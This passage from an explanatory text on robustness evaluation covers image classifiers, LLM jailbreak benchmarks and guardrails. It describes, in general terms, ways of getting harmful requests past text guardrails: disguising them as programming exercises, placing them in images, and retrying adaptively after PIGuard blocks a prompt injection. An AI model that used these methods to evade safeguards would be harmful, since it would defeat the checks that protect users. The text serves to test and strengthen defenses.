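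- **The model recognized the wrapper.** Developers can train a model to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even if the request inside is harmless. The model would then refuse the wrapper and not the content.
- **The model did not understand the prompt.** Some wrappers disguise the request, and a model that cannot decode it may give a harmless answer for reasons unrelated to safety.
- **The judges did not understand the response.** If the model answers in a disguised form, the judges may miss harmful content.
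- **The model was robust.** It may have identified the harmful request despite the wrapper.

The choice of requests may also have contributed. Maple and colleagues kept only requests that at least two of twelve models had answered unsafely when the request was in plain form. Rewording such a request could remove whatever had led models to answer it unsafely.

A model that refuses a request because of its wrapper has the same weakness as PIGuard, since an attacker who finds an unfamiliar wrapper may get an answer. Harmless requests in the same wrappers can test for this. A model that refuses them too is probably reacting to the wrapper, whereas one that answers them correctly has shown it can understand the prompt. As a related precaution, Maple and colleagues recommend reading safety scores alongside scores for general ability, because a system that does nothing is trivially safe.

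### What secret attacks can and cannot show

Maple and colleagues withhold the exact attacks, the wrapped prompts and the judges' configuration, both to avoid helping attackers and to limit overfitting. With this information, developers could train a model to refuse the test prompts or tune its responses to satisfy the judges. As with Kaggle's hidden labels, this protection lasts only while the test material stays private. MLCommons left out models that run only on their developers' servers partly because testing them would have meant sending the prompts to outside companies.

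In this version, the wrappers are better hidden than the requests. The 264 requests come from a public practice set of about 12,000, so a developer could have trained a model to refuse all of them. MLCommons plans to take future requests from a private set.

Maple and colleagues also tuned each attack's settings on three models and about 15 requests that were not in the final test. One of these models, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also among the eight tested and had helped generate the prompts for one attack, so its measured vulnerability may be too high.

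A secret set can expose a defense that has memorized particular public prompts. But the attacks come from known techniques, and the benchmark sends each prompt once, without revising it in response to the model's answer. The result estimates how a model handles techniques like these when the attacker does not adapt. If AgentDojo had kept its injections secret but written them in the same commanding style, PIGuard would probably still have blocked nearly all of them. The 28% success rate appeared only when an attacker could try again after failing.

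Secrecy also makes it harder to find mistakes in the attacks, such as the one Dhillon and Carlini found in public code. A similar mistake in a secret jailbreak would make every tested model look safer, and outside researchers could not inspect the jailbreak. MLCommons keeps full records for authorized auditors, and one of its member organizations has reviewed the attack code.

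## Which remedy detects which kind of overfitting

When a model does worse on new jailbreak prompts, evaluators can find out whether the requests or the wrappers made the difference by changing one at a time. The same design works for image classifiers. It takes four tests, which combine old and new images with an old and a new attack. The robust accuracies in this example are hypothetical:

| | Old images | New images |
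|---|---|---|
| Old attack | 60% | 58% |
| New attack | 31% | 29% |

The old images are those the developers could have used to choose a model, and the old attack is one they knew about during development. The old and new attacks must stay within the same threat model. In the bottom row, an image counts as correct only if the model withstands both attacks, so adding the new attack cannot raise a score.

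Accuracy falls by 2 points when only the images change. This drop estimates the image term, the part of the score that selection on the old images may have inflated. Accuracy falls by 29 points when only the attack changes, so the attack term is at least about that large. The main problem was therefore the original attack. If the top row had been 60% and 50% and the bottom row 58% and 48%, selection on the old images would have been the more likely main problem.

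Detecting a small difference between image sets requires many images. With 10,000 images in each set, the 2-point drop has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so it is probably not due to chance. With only 2,000 new images, as in CIFAR-10.1, the standard error would be 1.2 points and the drop could well be due to chance. The effect of changing the attack is easier to measure because both attacks run on the same images.

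The best single score to report is the 29% in the bottom right, because nobody selected the model on those images and the developers did not know the attack. But apart from sampling error, 29% is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

### Reference models

Both drops could have other causes. The new images may be harder, as they were in the replicated CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. The new attack may also be stronger against every model, in which case the defense did nothing special to make the old one fail. To check, evaluators can run a reference model, such as an ordinary adversarially trained network, through the same four tests. The scores here are again hypothetical:

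| | Old images, old attack | New images, old attack | Old images, new attack | New images, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 60% | 58% | 31% | 29% |
| Reference model | 50% | 48% | 49% | 47% |

Both models lost 2 points of accuracy on the new images, which suggests that these images are harder. The new attack lowered the defense's accuracy by 29 points and the reference model's by only 1, so about 28 points of the drop are specific to the defense. Even without a reference model, the new attack would prove that the defense's 60% accuracy estimate was too high. The reference model only helps explain why the old attack missed the additional successful adversarial examples.

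The comparison fails if the reference model's developers also selected it on the old images, because both scores would then be inflated and the inflation would cancel out. Evaluators can avoid this by training the reference model themselves and choosing its settings on a validation set.

A single reference model can also be misleading if its robustness differs greatly from the defense's. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured the robust accuracy of 706 models on new image sets, including blurred, foggy and noisy versions of the original images. In its main CIFAR-10 table, the most robust model fell from 70.7% to 44.4% on average, and the least robust fell from 43.3% to 25.3%. The first lost 26 points and the second 18, so the weaker model's loss would have been a poor estimate of how much the stronger one should lose.

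They therefore compared each model with a line fitted to many models:

excess robustness = R_new − β(R_old)

Here R_old and R_new are the model's robust accuracies on the old and new images, and β(R_old) is the robust accuracy that the line predicts on the new images. A line through just the two models above would predict about 37% for a model that scores 60% on the old images. A straight line fitted the results very well for most of the new image sets.

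A model can also fall below the line for reasons unrelated to selection, such as a weakness to noise. One adversarially trained model lost 46 points of robust accuracy when the images contained Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9, but this drop is not evidence that its developers reused the test images.

Li and colleagues also tested models against changes outside the usual limit, such as larger pixel changes, color shifts and spatial distortions. When the ranking included these changes, one model rose from 70th place to 3rd. Such tests measure robustness beyond the original threat model, but they cannot show that the original score was inflated, because the developers never claimed robustness to those changes.

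### Why a new attack is not like new data

New images can detect overfitting to test images because they are a random sample. Carlini and colleagues note that a few hundred or a few thousand random draws are often enough to estimate average-case robustness, but that random sampling cannot estimate worst-case robustness.

A set of attacks is not such a sample. Let Sₖ be the share of the population on which a model withstands all of the first k attacks. Then

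R ≤ Sₖ ≤ … ≤ S₂ ≤ S₁

Each new attack either lowers the upper bound on R or leaves it unchanged. Even if twenty attacks in a row leave it at 58%, a twenty-first could lower it to 5%. We can't compute a standard error for the gap between 58% and R from the earlier results. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none can.

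Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to a final evaluation on test data. The comparison is right about timing, since both should come after development has ended, but selection has opposite effects in the two cases. A developer who tests 100 models on the same images and reports the best score will tend to overstate that model's accuracy. An attacker who tries 100 attacks on each image and keeps any that succeeds gets closer to the defense's true robustness, because every success is a real adversarial example. If the defense makes random choices, a success may be a lucky draw, so the attacker should test the altered image again with new random choices.

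Once developers have tuned a model on a test set, any score it gets there may be inflated, so a heavily used test set needs replacing. An old attack is still worth keeping after developers have tuned a defense against it. Its failures are then weaker evidence of robustness, but if it succeeds, it still shows that the defense is vulnerable.

### What each remedy detects

| Remedy | What it can detect | What it misses |
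|---|---|---|
| Fresh images | Inflation from selection on the old images | Adversarial examples that the attack cannot find |
| Hidden test set | Inflation from selection on public images | Failed attacks, and selection on its own scores if people use it repeatedly |
| More images | Smaller differences between models or image sets | Failed attacks |
| New generic attack | A weak old attack, or a defense fitted to it | Weaknesses that only someone who studies the defense would find |
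| Attack types held out of development | A defense fitted to the attacks used in development | Weaknesses that the held-out attacks also miss |
| Adaptive attack | Adversarial examples hidden by the defense's design | Selection on the images, and weaknesses the attacker overlooks |
| Independent attackers | Weak or faulty attacks by the developers | Selection on the images, and weaknesses the outsiders overlook |
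| Certified bounds | Failed attacks on the tested images, if the bound is close to the attack's result | Selection on the images, and robustness that the method cannot prove |

Fresh images detect overfitting to the test images, and an adaptive attack detects overfitting to the attack algorithm, so an adaptive attack on fresh images tests for both. The Ladder and Thresholdout can keep a hidden test set reliable for more evaluations.

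Held-out attacks must differ in technique from those used in development. Carlini and colleagues point out that the basic iterative method, another common gradient attack, is nearly identical to PGD but lacks its random starting point. A developer who tunes a defense on one and tests it with the other learns little. An attack that uses only the predicted label is a better choice. It is slow, but a defense has fewer ways to block it by accident because it needs neither gradients nor class scores. Secret attack sets can also serve as held-out attacks, provided their techniques are new to the developers.

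### Planting adversarial examples

Evaluators can also test the attack itself, without inventing a stronger one. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this by modifying the defended network so that every tested image has an adversarial example. An attack that often fails to find these examples is too weak to support a claim of robustness.

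For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Generate slightly altered copies of the image, well within the permitted limit, and others exactly at the limit.
2. Run all the copies and the original image through the network, except for its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer to put the original and the slightly altered copies in one class and the copies at the limit in another. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
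4. Run the attack on the modified network, starting from the original image.

Each copy at the limit is now an adversarial example, because the change is permitted and the network gives the copy a different class. The earlier layers are unchanged, so anything in them that blocks the attack on the original defense should also block it here. Zimmermann and colleagues also scale the new layer's logits to match the original range, because very large or very small logits can make an attack fail.

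The test score is the share of images for which the attack finds an adversarial example, and an attack needs at least 0.95 to pass. The control is a random search with about as many tries as the attack makes queries. If random search succeeds nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy to be informative about the attack.

Evaluators can make the test harder by using more slightly altered copies or by moving the boundary between the classes closer to the planted examples. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack finds nearly every example. An attack fails the test if it doesn't get a nearly perfect score on any version.

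One defense had an accuracy of 32.3% under its developers' PGD attack, 8.2% under Auto-PGD and 0.7% under FAB. As the test became harder, both versions of PGD found fewer planted examples, while FAB, the strongest of the three attacks, still found them all.

The test also exposed a defense that nobody had broken before. Its developers had reported 60.15% robust accuracy, but their attack scored only 0.04, meaning it found a planted example for 4% of images. Zimmermann and colleagues traced the failure to batch normalization, which rescales values inside the network using averages. The developers' code let those averages change during the attack, which changed the network's behavior. With the averages fixed and 75 PGD steps instead of 20, the attack scored 1.0 and reduced the defense's accuracy to at most 1%.

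Defenses that detect adversarial examples need two versions of the test. One plants examples that the detector accepts, and the other requires the attack to find images that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector will probably fail the second version. The original attack on one such defense scored 0.26 and 0.63. A new attack that targeted the classifier and the detector together scored 0.99 and reduced the defense's robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

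Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published evaluations, all of which had overestimated robustness, and it flagged eleven. In one of the two it missed, the attack moved images away from the predicted label instead of the correct one, so when the classifier was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test could not reveal this mistake because the modified network always labels the original image correctly. In the other, the planted examples were too easy to find, and random search found more than 75% of them.

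Stronger attacks had broken all thirteen defenses, but four of those attacks also failed the test. The adversarial examples they found were still real, so a failed test casts doubt only on the results for images that the attack did not break.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Planted examples may be easier to find, and the test replaces the last layer, which can remove the feature that blocks an attack. In the dummy-class defense, that feature is the extra set of outputs. AutoAttack might find every planted example in a network without those outputs and still greatly overestimate the original defense's robustness. Zimmermann and colleagues advise developers of unusual defenses to design their own version of the test.

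### Certified bounds

A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to a particular image can alter the model's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate. It is a lower bound on the share of test images the model gets right under every permitted change, while accuracy under an attack is an upper bound.

Interval bound propagation is a simple way to obtain certificates. It starts with the range each color value may take, calculates the range each number in the next layer could take, and continues through to the logits. If the logit for cat must lie between 2 and 5 and no other logit can exceed 1.5, the model will always classify the image as a cat. If another logit might reach 2.4, the method cannot certify the image, even though the model may be robust on it, because the lowest cat logit and the highest competing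 logit might never occur together.

The ranges widen with every layer, so this method alone often proves little about a network that was not trained for it. Modern verifiers calculate tighter bounds and split hard cases into smaller ones, which takes far more computation.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) trains networks to be easier to verify. Each network learns from an adversarially trained network of the same design, with an added penalty for wide ranges in the logits. The table compares these networks with the adversarially trained ones on CIFAR-10.

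| Limit | Network | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarially trained | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| 2/255 | Trained for verification | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| 8/255 | Adversarially trained | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | Trained for verification | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |

For the last network, AutoAttack can have missed adversarial examples on at most 0.85% of the test images, so no new attack within the threat model could lower the network's robust accuracy by more than 0.85 points. Obtaining this certainty lowered accuracy by almost 20 points on unaltered images and by about 5 points under AutoAttack.

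Certification provided almost no information about the adversarially trained networks. The verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within its 1,000-second time limit, so the table gives about 0%. At the 8/255 limit, the proofs and the attack together show only that accuracy under every permitted change is between about 0% and 42%. Croce and colleagues leave certified bounds out of RobustBench partly because these bounds often greatly underestimate the robustness of networks that were not trained for certification.

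Certificates do not prevent test-point overfitting. Carlini and colleagues point out that these proofs generally cover only specific images. Developers who choose the model with the most certificates on the test images may therefore inflate its certified accuracy, even if every proof is correct. At the 8/255 limit, Melis and colleagues' network led the next-best network of a comparable type by 0.32 percentage points, or 32 of 10,000 images. Selection on the test images could easily produce a lead of that size.

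Fresh images turn certificates into a statement about the population. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) gives the necessary step for random changes to the input, and it works the same way for worst-case changes. If s of m randomly drawn images have certificates, then with probability at least 1 − ψ,

R ≥ s/m − √( ln(2/ψ) / 2m )

With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the formula subtracts about 1.4 points. If Melis and colleagues had used fresh images, a certified accuracy of 35.8% would guarantee at least 34.5% in the population. Adding the same margin to the AutoAttack score would give an upper bound of 38.1%. With 2,000 images, the margin would be 3 points.

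Some certificates hold only with high probability. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. Because it can test only a sample of the possible noise, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) calculates a lower bound on certified accuracy that could, with small probability, be too high.

Rounding is another possible source of error, because a proof that is valid in exact arithmetic may not hold when a program does the calculations. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) distinguishes the ideal size of the region in which the model's answer cannot change from the size that software calculates. If rounding makes the calculated region slightly too large, it can include an adversarial example.

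### When the test gives the defense extra information

A score can also be too high because the test gives the defense information it would not have in real use. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found such an error in tests of guardrails, filters that check prompts before a language model answers them.

In these tests, the attacker disguises a harmful request, for example as a programming exercise. In real use, a guardrail receives only the disguised prompt, but the test software also stores the original request, and an evaluator can pass the original to the guardrail by mistake.

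Zhang and colleagues tested one text guardrail in front of two models that accept both text and images, with 100 prompts per test. When the guardrail blocks a prompt, it returns a fixed refusal and the model never answers, so they could count the guardrail's refusals and the model's separately.

| What the guardrail read | Prompts blocked by the guardrail | Prompts refused by the model | Guardrail's share of refusals |
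|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised prompt | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

With the same attack, models and guardrail, the attack success rate was between 25% and 48% when the guardrail received the disguised prompt, and 1% when it received the original request.

Testing each combination of old and new requests with old and new disguises would not have exposed the error. The guardrail would still have received every request in plain language, without its disguise, so the attack success rate would probably have stayed near 1% in all four tests.

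The same error affected ECSO, a defense that has the model describe an image and then answer again from the description. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ECSO appeared to lower the attack success rate by 63 points when it had the original request. When it had only the disguised prompt, the reduction was 3 points and not statistically significant.

Most of the effect of giving ECSO the original request came from the step that writes the final answer, where the original request replaced the disguised one, so the model was no longer answering the attack. Zhang and colleagues had predicted that the original request would help ECSO recognize harm. A third defense, which rewords the prompt several times and takes a majority vote over the answers, gained nothing from the original request. It used the request only to choose among answers it had already generated from the disguised prompt.

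Even in a correctly run test, the model's own refusals can make a guardrail look more effective than it is. The text guardrail blocked all 100 harmful requests sent as plain text, but none when the same words were sent in an image. The attack success rate still rose only from 0% to 4%, because the model usually refused on its own. With a less cautious model behind the same guardrail, the success rate for requests in images was about 60%, the same as with no guardrail.

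Zhang and colleagues traced the scoring error to the published test code, which had only one field for the prompt and so could not distinguish the attacker's text from the original request. They examined four other test programs and a benchmark and found no other published result inflated this way, though some of the code would make the mistake easy. Evaluators can check for this error by recording the text each part of a defense reads and comparing it with what the attacker sent.
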